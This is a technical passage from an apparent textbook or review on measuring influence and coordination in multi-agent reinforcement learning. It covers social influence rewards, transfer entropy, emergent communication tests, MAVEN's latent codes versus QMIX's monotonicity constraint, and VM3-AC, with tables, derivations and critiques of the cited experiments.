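Finally, we need to know how B would respond to actions that A didn't take. With centralised training, the algorithm can run B's policy with a different input. Jaques and colleagues also tested a version in which agents have no access to each other's policies. Each agent instead trains a *model of other agents*, a network that predicts the others' next actions from its own view and everyone's latest actions. The agent can then use this model to predict how the others would have responded to a different action. In this version, influence is measured from one time step to the next, so every agent can influence every other. A receives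 the reward only when B is in view, because the model's predictions are better then. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that this may encourage agents to stay close together.

A model trained on past behaviour can be wrong about actions missing from its training data. In the lamp team, agent 1 always plays what the lamp shows, so the data would never include it playing heads while the lamp shows tails. The model would have to predict agent 2's response without any examples, and could attribute the lamp's effect to agent 1. If agent 1 sometimes ignored the lamp at random, the model could learn to separate the two effects. Randomness in the policies helps here, although it makes CCM less reliable.

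### Cleanup and Harvest

Jaques and colleagues tested influence in two games for five agents, who earn a point for each apple they collect. In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and an agent can't collect apples while cleaning. In *Harvest*, apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, so a group that picks too many too quickly runs out. Each agent receives its own reward, which tempts it to leave the cleaning or the restraint to others. The total reward at the end of training was as follows:

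| Training method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward only | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion (earlier method) | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with a model of other agents | 392 | 588 |

*Inequity aversion* penalises agents when their rewards differ too much from the rest of the group's, so they need to see one another's rewards, which influence doesn't require. All three versions of influence beat ordinary training in both games, but none beat inequity aversion in both.

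The scores come from the best settings found in a search, with five training runs for each. Seeing the others' actions helped even without an influence reward, but agents that also had the reward eventually did significantly better.

In Harvest, Jaques and colleagues excluded runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples. Such an agent raises the group's total reward because it is easier for the other four to harvest sustainably. Total reward is therefore a doubtful measure of cooperation here. Jaques and colleagues also multiplied it by an index of how equally the agents shared it, and the influence methods still scored higher.

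Recordings of successful Cleanup agents suggest how influence might help. In one, a single agent trained for influence moved only to go after apples, while the other agents wandered as they waited for apples. When the influencer set off towards an apple that a neighbour couldn't see, the neighbour could infer that an apple was there, and its action probabilities changed. Training for influence had turned movement into a signal, much as goal information did for Alice, though this is one example from a high-scoring team.

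An agent can influence another by helping it or by getting in its way, and Jaques and colleagues accept that the result may depend on the task and on the weight given to influence. They built a small test in which one agent could free another from a box or carry on eating apples, which never ran out. The agent never opened the box with ordinary training, but did so in 88% of episodes with the influence reward.

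Jaques and colleagues argue that influence through messages is safer because the listener acts only to earn ordinary reward, so it should ignore messages that don't help it. Across 100 training runs with various settings, agents influenced more by messages also earned more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This fits the argument but doesn't prove it, since successful learning might produce both attentive listeners and high rewards.

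### Transfer entropy and its critics

To compute influence, we need B's policy or a good model of it. *Transfer entropy*, which the physicist Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000, needs only the recorded behaviour. It measures how much the past of one series $X$ helps to predict the present of another series $Y$, once we know the past of $Y$:

$$T_{X\to Y}=I(Y_t;X_{<t}\mid Y_{<t})$$

Transfer entropy is Granger's test expressed in bits. In the copying team, the transfer entropy is 0.53 bits from agent 1 to agent 2 and zero in the other direction, which is correct. But the lamp team gets the same 0.53 bits unless we also condition on the lamp's past. This extended version, called *causation entropy*, works only for common causes that somebody has recorded.

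James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, argue that transfer entropy doesn't measure the flow of information even when there is no hidden common cause. Suppose agent 1 tosses a coin at every step. Agent 2 switches between left and right after heads, and repeats its last action after tails. The transfer entropy from agent 1 to agent 2 is 1 bit. But knowing only the coin toss, or only agent 2's last action, doesn't help us predict agent 2's next action. We need both, so James and colleagues say it is wrong to attribute the whole bit to agent 1.

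Transfer entropy can also miss an influence. Suppose agents 1 and 2 each toss a coin at every step, and agent 3 goes left if their previous tosses matched and right if they didn't. The transfer entropy from either agent to agent 3 is zero, although together they fully determine what it does. Causation entropy detects both influences, but it assigns 1 bit to each agent even though agent 3's action contains only 1 bit in total.

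Both errors occur because conditioning on a variable removes its influence but also adds synergy, the information that two sources provide only in combination. Intrinsic transfer entropy, a later variant, leaves synergy out. *Inter-Scale Information Flow as a Surrogate for Downward Causation* (2017) computes both the original and intrinsic versions and treats agreement between them as a sign that there is no synergy.

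The first example is not much of a problem for judging whether agents respond to one another, because agent 2 does respond to the coin. Changing the toss would change its action every time. The second example is more serious, because a team-mate may well watch two others at once, and a test of one pair at a time would miss this. A counterfactual test would detect the response if it changed agent 1's toss while keeping agent 2's fixed. But it would also assign 1 bit to each of these two agents, so influences on the same agent can't just be added together. James and colleagues suspect that measures based on interventions share the problem.

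### Pursuers at half the evader's speed

Grupen and colleagues used an observational measure to study whether pursuers signal to one another through their positions. In their game, three pursuers chase a faster evader that heads for the widest gap between them. The arena wraps around at the edges, so the evader can't escape for good. The pursuers learn separately, with no shared critic. At the start of training, they are 20% faster than the evader, but they slow down as training continues. Early on, they also learn from examples of running straight at the evader.

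The trained pursuers could catch the evader at half its speed. Grupen and colleagues compared them with three other teams:

- *Greedy* pursuers run straight at the evader and ignore one another. They began to fail once the evader was as fast as they were.
- *Pincer* pursuers follow a hand-written rule for surrounding the evader. They failed at 80% of its speed.
- *Partially sighted* pursuers went through the same training but couldn't see their team-mates. They also failed at 80%.

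The partially sighted team is the most informative comparison. Each member always approached the evader from the same side, a fixed convention that doesn't require responding to team-mates. This worked until the evader became too fast. The fully sighted pursuers also had preferred sides but could depart from them. The two teams differed only in whether they could see their team-mates, so seeing them must have helped.

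Grupen and colleagues measured the signalling as the mutual information between one pursuer's action and another's next action. They call this *instantaneous coordination*, after a measure that Jaques and colleagues used. It reached 0.375 bits per step for the fully sighted pursuers and at most 0.15 bits for the others. It also rose as the pursuers got slower, when they presumably needed each other more.

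These figures are weaker evidence than the comparison between teams. The measure doesn't account for the evader's position, so chasing the same target can raise the pursuers' score. The greedy pursuers' score rose slightly at low speeds even though they ignored their team-mates, an effect Grupen and colleagues call "phantom coordination".

Conditioning on the positions of all the agents wouldn't solve this, because the pursuers' policies are deterministic. Once we know the positions, each pursuer's action is certain, so the mutual information between their actions is zero. The experimenters would have to replace one pursuer's action with one it wouldn't normally take and see whether the others changed course.

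It is also not obvious which behaviours count as communication. Grupen, Lee and Selman wrote in *Low-Bandwidth Communication Emerges Naturally in Multi-Agent Learning Systems* (2020) that the pincer strategy didn't support communication between the predators. In their 2022 study, they listed the same strategy as capable of implicit communication, because each pursuer adjusts its position in the circle in response to the others' positions.

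### Messages that nobody uses

It is easier to study what counts as communication when agents have a separate channel for messages. Lowe and colleagues distinguish *positive signalling*, where a message depends on what the sender sees or does, from *positive listening*, where the message changes the receiver's behaviour. Most of the measures they reviewed test only for positive signalling. One is *speaker consistency*, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action.

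In their experiment, two agents see a table of payoffs, exchange messages and then choose their actions. When the payoffs stayed the same in every round, the agents didn't learn to communicate. When the payoffs changed at random, the messages began to predict the sender's action. To check whether this made any difference, Lowe and colleagues trained other agents whose messages were replaced with random ones before they arrived. They measured speaker consistency for the messages the agents had tried to send:

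| Training condition | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal messages | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Messages scrambled on the way | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| No training of the message output | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Scrambling made no clear difference, so usefulness to the receiver can't explain why the messages became informative. The last two rows suggest that they became informative because an agent's action and message normally come from the same network. That network learns to sort situations by which action is best, so even an untrained message output tends to vary with the action. When separate networks produced the action and the message, the link between them almost disappeared.

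Lowe and colleagues also tested directly whether receivers listen to messages, using a measure close to that of Jaques and colleagues. To compute this measure, the *causal influence of communication*, they changed the message and calculated how far the receiver's action probabilities shifted. The score was within 2% of its minimum in 89% of games with two actions and 99.9% of those with eight. The reported minimum is the natural logarithm of the number of possible messages, although it should be zero for a mutual information, so only the excess over it is meaningful. The receivers seem to have ignored the messages because they could already predict the sender's action from the payoffs.

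Switching the messages off after training would be a less reliable test. Neural networks can fail on unfamiliar inputs, so performance might drop even if the messages contained nothing useful.

When instantaneous coordination is applied to messages, a common cause can produce the same score as listening, although Lowe and colleagues treat the score as sufficient evidence of listening. For example, if one agent announces rain and another takes an umbrella because it can see the rain too, the announcement predicts the umbrella even if nobody listens.

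A message can influence the receiver without being informative. If a sender picks "left" or "right" by tossing a coin and the receiver always obeys, the influence is 1 bit, but the message contains no information about the world. The agents may still benefit, as they do from any shared random signal. To show that one agent told another something, we need evidence that the message depends on what the sender knows and that it changes what the receiver does. Speaker consistency was also higher in Jaques and colleagues' influence-trained agents, but Lowe and colleagues' results show that this could be a by-product of the network, so the influence score is better evidence that the messages affected the receivers' behavior.

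The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) defines listening more loosely, so that an agent still counts as listening if it actively processes a message and then decides to disregard it. A measure based on the receiver's actions can't detect this kind of listening, so researchers would have to look inside the receiver's network.

### Agents that leave the work to others

When a team shares one reward, an agent can earn it without doing anything. Researchers call such agents *lazy*. In *Learning Independently from Causality in Multi-Agent Environments*, Pina, De Silva and Artaud try to prevent this by giving each agent the team's reward only when that agent helped to cause it. Their test, based on the idea of transfer entropy, is whether the agent's past observations help to predict the team's reward.

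In practice, though, they use a hand-written rule instead of computing transfer entropy. Their test task is a warehouse where four robots deliver boxes that each take two robots to carry. The rule gives a robot credit if it was carrying a box when the reward arrived or just before. With this rule, the team earned much more reward than with ordinary independent learning. In one successful episode, all four robots delivered about the same number of boxes, whereas one of the ordinarily trained robots delivered almost none.

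In *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, Pina and colleagues (2023) replaced the rule with a neural network that learns causal links from recordings of successful episodes. The network agreed with hand-written rules in 95% of cases in a three-agent StarCraft battle, but only 68% in a predator–prey game. In most of the errors, it gave credit to agents that the rules excluded. Pina and colleagues consider these errors fairly harmless, since those agents then learn from the team's reward as usual. In a five-agent battle, all five agents fired at the enemy when trained with the network, but only two ever did with ordinary training.

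The hand-written rules are a rough standard for judging the network. In the predator–prey game, they count an agent as a cause of the capture if it could see the prey just beforehand, even if it did nothing. The method also measures something different from influence between agents, since an agent can contribute to the reward without responding to anyone. And an idle agent isn't always a problem, as the Harvest runs show.

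### Influence over several steps

The measure Jaques and colleagues used covers only an agent's effect on another's next action. Some recent methods instead measure effects on team-mates' states, such as their position or health. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* computes its bonus for affecting team-mates as a conditional mutual information, given the current situation. This measures whether an agent is able to affect a team-mate in that situation, whichever action it picks. For example, a robot has a lot of influence on another when heading towards it at close range, and almost none when far away. The reward therefore draws agents towards situations where they can affect one another. *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead directs the influence of several agents towards the same key parts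 of the state.

Two problems remain. An action may affect a team-mate only several steps later, and the effect may be harmful. *MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both with predators chasing prey. A predator that steps aside may help its partner reach a good position later, while one that cuts across its partner's path has a large effect but lets the prey escape.

MAGIC trains a network to predict how the environment changes, and uses it to simulate the next few steps. It runs one simulation with the agent's real action and usually 64 with alternative actions. Only the first action differs, and after that all the agents follow their current policies. The influence score $c_i$ is the average distance between the team-mates' simulated states under the real action and their simulated states under the alternatives. This distance is not an amount of information, so it can't be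 expressed in bits.

To discourage harmful influence, MAGIC multiplies the score by a *gate*:

$$r_i=r_{\text{team}}+\lambda\,\kappa\,c_i$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the weight of influence, and $\kappa$ is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the team's prospects have just improved by more than expected. The gate is the same for every agent, so an agent that hinders a team-mate can still receive the bonus if the others do well at that moment.

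Over six StarCraft battles, teams trained with MAGIC won 86.0% of the time, compared with 78.1% for the earlier situation-dependent method and 73.3% for the same learning algorithm without any influence reward. On three of these battles, Yu and colleagues tested what each part contributed:

| Training method | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| No influence reward | 75.6% |
| One step ahead, with the gate | 82.5% |
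| Three steps ahead, without the gate | 84.4% |
| Three steps ahead, with the gate | 88.8% |

Both looking further ahead and filtering out harmful influence helped. But win rates don't show whether the trained agents respond to each other more, since agents can win some StarCraft battles without seeing one another. A high MAGIC score wouldn't show this either, because shoving a team-mate aside also raises it.

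Looking further ahead helps only while the simulation is accurate. With eight steps, the win rate fell to 74.7%, slightly below the rate with no influence reward. With ten, it fell to 68.2%, and the simulation could no longer be used to distinguish actions with large effects from actions with small ones.

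## MAVEN: a latent variable that selects the team's joint behaviour

Influence rewards encourage agents to respond to one another. Agents can also coordinate without responding to one another, if they commit to the same plan before they start. *MAVEN* (Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) uses this idea in a learning algorithm called multi-agent variational exploration. The algorithm draws a code $z$ at the start of every episode and gives it to all the agents as an extra input. This code is a *latent variable*. It is not part of the environment's state, and it has no meaning before training. To keep the agents from ignoring it, training raises the mutual information between $z$ and the team's trajectory.

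This quantity is much like goal information, with an arbitrary code in place of Alice's goal, except that every agent knows the code, so none has to infer it. Mahajan and colleagues wanted to improve exploration rather than measure coordination. But one could compute it for any team with a shared code, so it matters what a high value would mean.

### Why QMIX prefers 10 to 10.4

MAVEN addresses a weakness in QMIX, then the leading method on the StarCraft battles. QMIX is a form of *Q-learning*, in which an agent estimates the *value* of each action (the return it can expect after taking it) and usually picks the action with the highest value. A team could do the same with joint actions, but six agents with ten actions each have a million joint actions to compare.

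QMIX avoids this search. Each agent $i$ learns a *utility* $q_i$ for each of its own actions, and a *mixing network* combines the utilities into an estimate $Q_{tot}$ of the joint action's value. As *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, a constraint on the mixing network makes it possible to split the joint decision among the agents:

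$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial q_i}\ge 0$$

Raising one agent's utility can never lower the team's estimated value, so if each agent picks its own best action, the team gets the joint action with the highest estimate. This takes 60 comparisons instead of a million.

The drawback is that each agent has a single order of preference over its actions in a given situation, whatever the others do. Mahajan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game for two agents. The table gives the payoff for each joint action, followed in brackets by the value that QMIX learned when it tried all nine equally often:

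| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 10.4 (6.08) | 0 (6.08) | 10 (8.95) |
| Agent 1 plays B | 0 (6.00) | 10 (5.99) | 10 (8.87) |
| Agent 1 plays C | 10 (8.99) | 10 (8.99) | 10 (11.87) |

Action A is agent 1's best choice if agent 2 plays A, but its worst if agent 2 plays B. Because agent 1's ranking of its actions depends on what agent 2 does, the game is *nonmonotonic*. QMIX's highest estimate is for both agents playing C, so they do, and receive 10. That estimate is 11.87, more than any payoff in the game. The zero payoffs next to the best joint action lower QMIX's estimate for that action to 6.08.

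Losing 0.4 hardly matters, but the loss can be much larger. Suppose the best payoff is $10+\delta$ and the rest of the table stays the same. With equal visits to every cell, QMIX amounts to a search for the monotonic table with the smallest squared error, and there are two candidates:

- If A is the worst action, the best fit puts 10 in the six cells worth 10 and the average of the other three, $(10+\delta)/3$, in each of those. The squared error is $\tfrac{2}{3}(10+\delta)^2$.
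- If A is the best action, the best fit puts $10+\delta$ in the top left cell and 7.5 everywhere else. The squared error is 150.

The first error is smaller until $\delta$ reaches 5. QMIX would therefore choose a joint action worth 10 even if the best one were worth almost 15. The paper's first theorem generalises this result. For any number of agents with at least three actions each, there are games in which QMIX learns an inferior policy under uniform exploration, however long it trains. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still analyses QMIX as a search for the closest monotonic table.

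The second theorem covers *ε-greedy* exploration, which QMIX normally uses. Agents take a random action with probability $\varepsilon$, which shrinks during training, and otherwise take the action that looks best. The theorem gives a minimum probability that QMIX will learn an inferior policy. Mahajan and colleagues conclude from this that for a fixed amount of training, more exploration makes QMIX *less* likely to find the best joint action, because the constraint prevents the network from representing that action's true value.

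The proof seems to contain a slip, though. With an exploration rate of 8/9, its assumptions make all nine joint actions in the example equally common, so its limit on $\delta$ should match the first theorem's limit of 5. The printed formula gives 32 because it omits a factor of 1/8. With that factor restored, the argument works only if the agents explore more than 57% of the time, and the proof's later allowance for chance rules out even those cases. The first theorem is unaffected, but the claim that exploration can backfire needs support from experiments.

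### One code for a whole episode

MAVEN keeps QMIX's constraint and learns several monotonic value functions instead of one. Training repeats the following steps:

1. Feed the initial state and a random number into a small network, the *hierarchical policy*, which outputs $z$. In the experiments $z$ has 16 possible values.
2. Give $z$ to every agent. As Leroy, Ernst and colleagues (2020), in *QVMix and QVMix-Max*, describe it, another network turns $z$ into the weights of the last layer of each agent's utility network, so the same observations can lead to different utilities under different codes.
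3. Play the whole episode with $z$ fixed.
4. Update the agents and the mixing network by Q-learning, which brings the estimated value of each joint action closer to the reward that followed plus the estimated value of the best next joint action.
5. Raise the mutual information between $z$ and the trajectory.
6. Update the hierarchical policy so that codes with high returns become more likely.

The full objective combines three terms:

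$$\max\;\; J_{RL}+\lambda_{MI}\,J_V-\lambda_{QL}\,L_{QL}$$

Here $J_{RL}$ is the return used to train the hierarchical policy, $J_V$ is an estimate of the mutual information, $L_{QL}$ is the error in Q-learning, and the two $\lambda$s are weights.

In the game above, one code could lead to a table in which both agents prefer A, and another to a table in which both prefer C. Neither table has to be accurate, because the hierarchical policy compares the payoffs the team actually gets, 10.4 and 10, without using the mixing network.

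Fixing $z$ for an episode also helps when a good strategy takes many steps to produce a reward. If two agents have to walk down a long passage together, separate random moves will almost never get them to the end, but a value of $z$ that sends both of them down the passage will. Mahajan and colleagues call this *committed exploration*.

After training, the team draws $z$ once per episode and each agent then acts on its own observations. All the agents still have to receive the same code, and the hierarchical policy needs the full initial state, which no single agent may be able to see. The code can therefore tell the agents something about their surroundings. Mahajan and colleagues found that in one StarCraft battle, similar starting states came to receive the same code. So $z$ is partly a shared random signal and partly a message about the environment. (*A Maximum Mutual Information Framework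 for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* introduces a latent variable for another purpose, to make simultaneous actions dependent.)

### Bounding the information with a guessing network

Nothing in Q-learning requires different codes to produce different behaviour. Every code could lead to the same joint strategy, a failure called *collapse*. The mutual information would then be zero, so maximising it should prevent collapse. By definition,

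$$I(z;\tau)=H(z)-H(z\mid\tau)$$

where $\tau$ is the trajectory. The first term is easy to compute from the probabilities of the codes. The second requires $p(z\mid\tau)$, the true probability of each code given a trajectory, and there are far too many possible trajectories to work this out.

The solution is to train a *discriminator*, a network that reads the trajectory and outputs its own probabilities $q(z\mid\tau)$. We can bring $q$ into the formula by adding and subtracting its logarithm:

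$$-H(z\mid\tau)=\mathbb{E}[\log_2 p(z\mid\tau)]=\mathbb{E}[\log_2 q(z\mid\tau)]+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{p(z\mid\tau)}{q(z\mid\tau)}\right]$$

The last term is the average KL divergence of the true probabilities from the discriminator's. It can't be negative, so leaving it out can only make the total smaller:

$$I(z;\tau)\;\ge\; H(z)+\mathbb{E}[\log_2 q(z\mid\tau)]$$

The right-hand side is a *variational lower bound*, which MAVEN maximises as $J_V$. The two sides differ by the divergence we left out, so the bound is exact when the discriminator's probabilities are correct.

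With 16 equally likely codes, $H(z)$ is 4 bits. If the discriminator always gives the true code a probability of 0.9, the second term is $\log_2 0.9\approx-0.15$, and the bound certifies 3.85 bits. This is not the same as guessing correctly 90% of the time. Suppose the discriminator gives 0.9 to its favourite code and splits the remaining 0.1 equally among the other 15, and its favourite is right nine times in ten. The bound is then

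$$4+0.9\log_2 0.9+0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{15}\approx 4-0.14-0.72=3.14\text{ bits}$$

A discriminator that gives every code a probability of 1/16 yields a bound of zero, and one that is confidently wrong yields a negative bound. A low bound may therefore reflect a poor discriminator rather than a lack of information. Other bounds of this kind share this weakness.

The bound also depends on how often the team uses each code. As the hierarchical policy learns which codes bring the most reward, it picks them more often and $H(z)$ falls. If it picks one code 90% of the time and the rest equally often, $H(z)$ is 0.86 bits, and the mutual information can't be higher. A team that has found its best plan and always follows it scores zero, so a falling score can be a sign of successful learning. Mahajan and colleagues counter the fall in $H(z)$ with a small bonus for keeping the choice of code random.

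### From the matrix game to a blocked corridor

The first experiment extends the nonmonotonic game to ten steps. A zero payoff ends the episode, and the rewards that distinguish the best path from the second-best come only at the end. The best policy starts with the top left joint action, finishes with the bottom right one, and earns 13. Over 20 training runs, the median QMIX team got stuck at 10, while the median MAVEN team reached 13.

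Mahajan and colleagues then tested MAVEN on StarCraft, where it did much better than QMIX and three other methods on two of the hardest battles. In *corridor*, six units have to hold a narrow passage against 24 enemies, and in *6h_vs_8z*, six units have to concentrate their fire to beat eight. On easier battles, MAVEN and QMIX did about equally well. Leroy and colleagues later compared the two on eight mostly easier battles, with ten training runs for each method, and also found little difference. Their final win rates never differed by more than three percentage points.

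In the experiment that reveals most about $z$, two marines can attack the enemy through a short corridor or a long one. Mahajan and colleagues closed the short corridor halfway through training, after five million steps. The QMIX team never recovered, but the MAVEN team quickly switched to the long corridor. Mahajan and colleagues explain that MAVEN had already associated that route with one of its codes. The hierarchical policy only had to make this code more likely, whereas QMIX had to learn the route again while choosing about 5% of its actions at random.

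This is good evidence that the codes can store different joint plans. A more direct test would be to set $z$ by hand and record which corridor each marine takes. That would also show whether both marines depend on the code or one uses it and the other follows its teammate.

MAVEN also earned more reward than the other methods in a cave with branching tunnels, where two marines get a bonus only if they take the correct sequence of turns.

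The researchers tested which parts of the algorithm matter by removing some of them on a small corridor map. Choosing codes uniformly at random, instead of learning which to choose, made the results worse, and also removing the mutual information term made them worse still. Keeping the learned choice of codes but dropping the information term gave better results than having neither. Both parts therefore seem to help, at least on this map. Performance changed little whether the discriminator identified the code at every step or only from the whole trajectory, and it was only loosely related to the number of codes.

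### Tuned QMIX and a new benchmark

Later work makes MAVEN's StarCraft results look weaker. In *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021) kept QMIX's constraint but changed training details such as the optimiser, the network size and how slowly exploration decreased. With settings tuned for each battle, QMIX's win rate rose from 0% to 100% on *corridor* and from 0% to 93% on *6h_vs_8z*, the two battles where MAVEN had its best results. With the same settings for every battle, QMIX still won 100% and 84%, respectively.

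If QMIX can win every battle in *corridor*, the monotonic constraint can't be why it failed before. Hu, Harding and colleagues argue that StarCraft suits QMIX because the team's reward is easy to divide among its members, for example by how much damage each one does. In their tests, methods that loosened the constraint did worse on average than QMIX. They did not retune MAVEN in the same way, so we don't know how much it would have gained.

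The constraint still matters in other tasks. In a matrix game that pays 12 if both agents choose the first action and −12 if only one does, QMIX learns to avoid the first action. Hu, Harding and colleagues got QMIX to learn the joint action that pays 12 by changing the penalty to −0.5, which works only if the designer is allowed to change the rewards and knows which ones to change.

Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monotonicity*, removed the constraint. Without it, the agents' separate choices may not form the best joint action. But the paper proves that solutions with this mismatch are unstable in single-state games where agents mostly take the action that looks best, so training should move away from such solutions. One of the test games resembles Mahajan and colleagues' example, with a best payoff of 12 and a second-best of 10. Ordinary QMIX reached 10, and the unconstrained version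 reached 12. The unconstrained version also beat QMIX on *corridor* and two other StarCraft battles, although there it also used a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states.

So MAVEN identified a real problem in some games, but a latent variable is not the only way to fix it. The evidence on whether more exploration helps QMIX is mixed. Hu, Cui and colleagues found that a higher exploration rate didn't help ordinary QMIX but did help the unconstrained version. Hu, Harding and colleagues found that letting exploration fade over 500,000 steps instead of 100,000 raised QMIX's win rate by 38% on *6h_vs_8z*, but that a million steps made training collapse. More exploration therefore doesn't always hurt QMIX, even if it can't overcome the constraint in games like the one above.

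MAVEN's lead on *corridor* and *6h_vs_8z* is unlikely to come from a code that selects one of 16 memorised scripts, although such a code might be enough in battles that always start the same way. Ellis and colleagues found that the blind StarCraft agents described earlier could not learn a good policy in four battles, including these two.

Ellis and colleagues built SMACv2 to replace the old benchmark, and it gives each team random units and starting positions. Blind agents failed on every map. Teams with normal observations won about half of the even battles and very few of those in which the enemy had more units. Ellis and colleagues tested QMIX and three other learning methods but not MAVEN, so their results don't show whether choosing a plan at the start helps when every battle starts differently.

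### When one agent carries the whole code

If training succeeds and we can use the discriminator to certify almost 4 bits, then someone who watches the team can tell which code it received, but the code may not coordinate the agents.

Suppose that in a team of three, agent 1 begins every episode with four moves to the left or right, in a different order for each of the 16 codes, while the other two agents ignore the code and always behave the same way. The trajectory determines $z$ completely, so the mutual information between them is 4 bits. It would also be 4 bits if each code put all three agents into a different formation. The task reward discourages agent 1's opening moves only if they lower the team's performance.

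In MAVEN the difference between codes can be even smaller, because the discriminator takes as input the agents' action probabilities and not just their actions. This lets the gradient of the objective pass directly into the agents' networks. If an agent goes left with probability 0.60 under one code and 0.61 under another, a good enough discriminator can distinguish the codes. But after training, agents always take the action with the highest utility, so this agent will go left under both.

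Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration*, criticize objectives of this kind on similar grounds. Since the information can't exceed $H(z)$, an agent can reach the maximum through "minor, agent-centric variations" that have nothing to do with its partner. An agent that explores widely and one that barely moves can both reach it, and the objective then scores them equally.

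We can find out which agents use the code by computing Alice's action information separately for each agent, with the code in place of the goal. *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (2026) derives this quantity for a single policy that receives a code. In the team above, it would be high for agent 1 and zero for the others. As with Alice's base policy, the derivation does not hold if different codes lead the team to different states.

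Even this check doesn't settle whether the code coordinates the team. Two agents could ignore $z$ and still coordinate by following a third that uses it, or all three could change their behaviour with $z$ in unrelated ways. It would be more informative to give one agent a different code from its team-mates and see whether the return falls. If it does, the agents probably use the shared code to coordinate. But they would never have met mixed codes in training, so some of the drop might come from unfamiliar inputs, as with the double pendulum.

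Another approach is to change the objective. *Skill Discovery of Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) maximises the information between $z$ and the states of all the agents together, while adversarial training suppresses the effect of $z$ on the state of any single agent. Agent 1's private routine would then add nothing to the objective. Two agents would satisfy it if they ended up on the same side of a room under one code and on opposite sides under the other, with each agent equally likely to be on either side. One agent's position would then reveal nothing about $z$, but the two positions together would identify it. To do this, at least one agent has to see where the other goes, or the two have to share a random signal besides $z$.

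The restriction also excludes some good coordination. In the map with two corridors, a useful code sends both marines the same way, so the position of either marine reveals the code. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Skill Discovery* avoids this conflict by learning separate skills for the team and for its individual members. *Variational Offline Multi-agent Skill Discovery* (2024) discovers patterns of coordination among agents in recordings of several tasks and treats these patterns as multi-agent skills. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) uses no shared code and rewards each agent for its own contribution to the team's exploration, so fewer agents explore the same things.

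### Codes for partners and for language models

It is also doubtful whether maximising this information encourages exploration in general. *Explore, Discover and Learn* (2020) analyses single agents that learn a separate skill for each code by visiting states from which the code can be inferred. Such an agent gets more reward for returning to known states than for discovering new ones, even if it estimates all the probabilities perfectly. MAVEN is less prone to this problem because its objective includes actions as well as states, and because the return also guides the choice of code. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) adds that, for agents with complicated bodies, behaviours can be easy to distinguish without being coherent or useful. It uses competitive games to produce useful behaviour, and mutual information only to sort that behaviour into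 skills.

Ahmad and colleagues try to link the codes to the partner's behaviour. Their agent plays Overcooked with many different partners and switches between skills during an episode. Training makes the network represent the resulting states similarly when the same skill is used with different partners, and differently when the skills differ. The method consistently outperformed earlier ones, including with partners modelled on human players. These results are better evidence of adaptation than the training objective, since a skill that doesn't depend on the partner would also look the same with every partner.

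In 2026 the same objective also appeared in the training of language models, where each code selects a different way of answering a question. *UpSkill* (2026) relates the mutual information between codes and answers to *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) starts from the other way of writing the mutual information:

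$$I(\tau;z)=H(\tau)-H(\tau\mid z)$$

Raising it makes the model's lines of reasoning vary between codes but keeps them consistent within each code. Rewarding randomness alone would make every line of reasoning less predictable. Distinct codes have a clearer benefit here than in a team, because a model can try several codes on the same question and needs only one to work. A MAVEN team gets one code per episode, and all its members must act well under it.

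## Mutual information between simultaneous actions: VM3-AC

MAVEN's objective can reach its maximum when a single agent uses the shared code and the others ignore it. VM3-AC (variational maximum mutual information multi-agent actor-critic) also gives all the agents a shared random input, but it trains them to raise the mutual information between their *actions*, which takes at least two agents. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *A Variational Approach to Mutual Information-Based Coordination for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, designed it for agents that act simultaneously. Social influence only covers one agent's effect on what another does afterwards. Kim and colleagues argue that reacting a step later is too slow for, say, a pack of wolves, which catches more prey by closing in together.

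### The meeting game

A decentralised team's policy is the product of its members' policies. So if two agents both know the state $s$ and act simultaneously, the mutual information between their actions given $s$ is zero, and adding it to the return would change nothing.

Independence also limits what a team can do. *Signal Instructed Coordination in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of two drivers at a junction. We want driver A to go and B to stop half the time, and the reverse the other half. Let $p$ be the chance that A goes and $q$ the chance that B stops. We need $pq=\tfrac12$ and $(1-p)(1-q)=\tfrac12$, which together imply $p+q=1$. But two numbers that add to 1 have a product of at most $\tfrac14$, so no pair of independent policies can achieve this. A traffic light that both drivers can see solves the problem, even though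 its signal carries no information about the cars.

A simpler game shows the difference between dependence and success. Two robots must meet at either a fountain or a clock. Both places are equally good, and the robots choose simultaneously without communicating.

| How the robots choose | Chance of meeting | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Each tosses its own fair coin | 50% | 0 bits |
| Both follow one fair coin | 100% | 1 bit |
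| Both always go to the fountain | 100% | 0 bits |
| Both see one fair coin, but one does the opposite | 0% | 1 bit |

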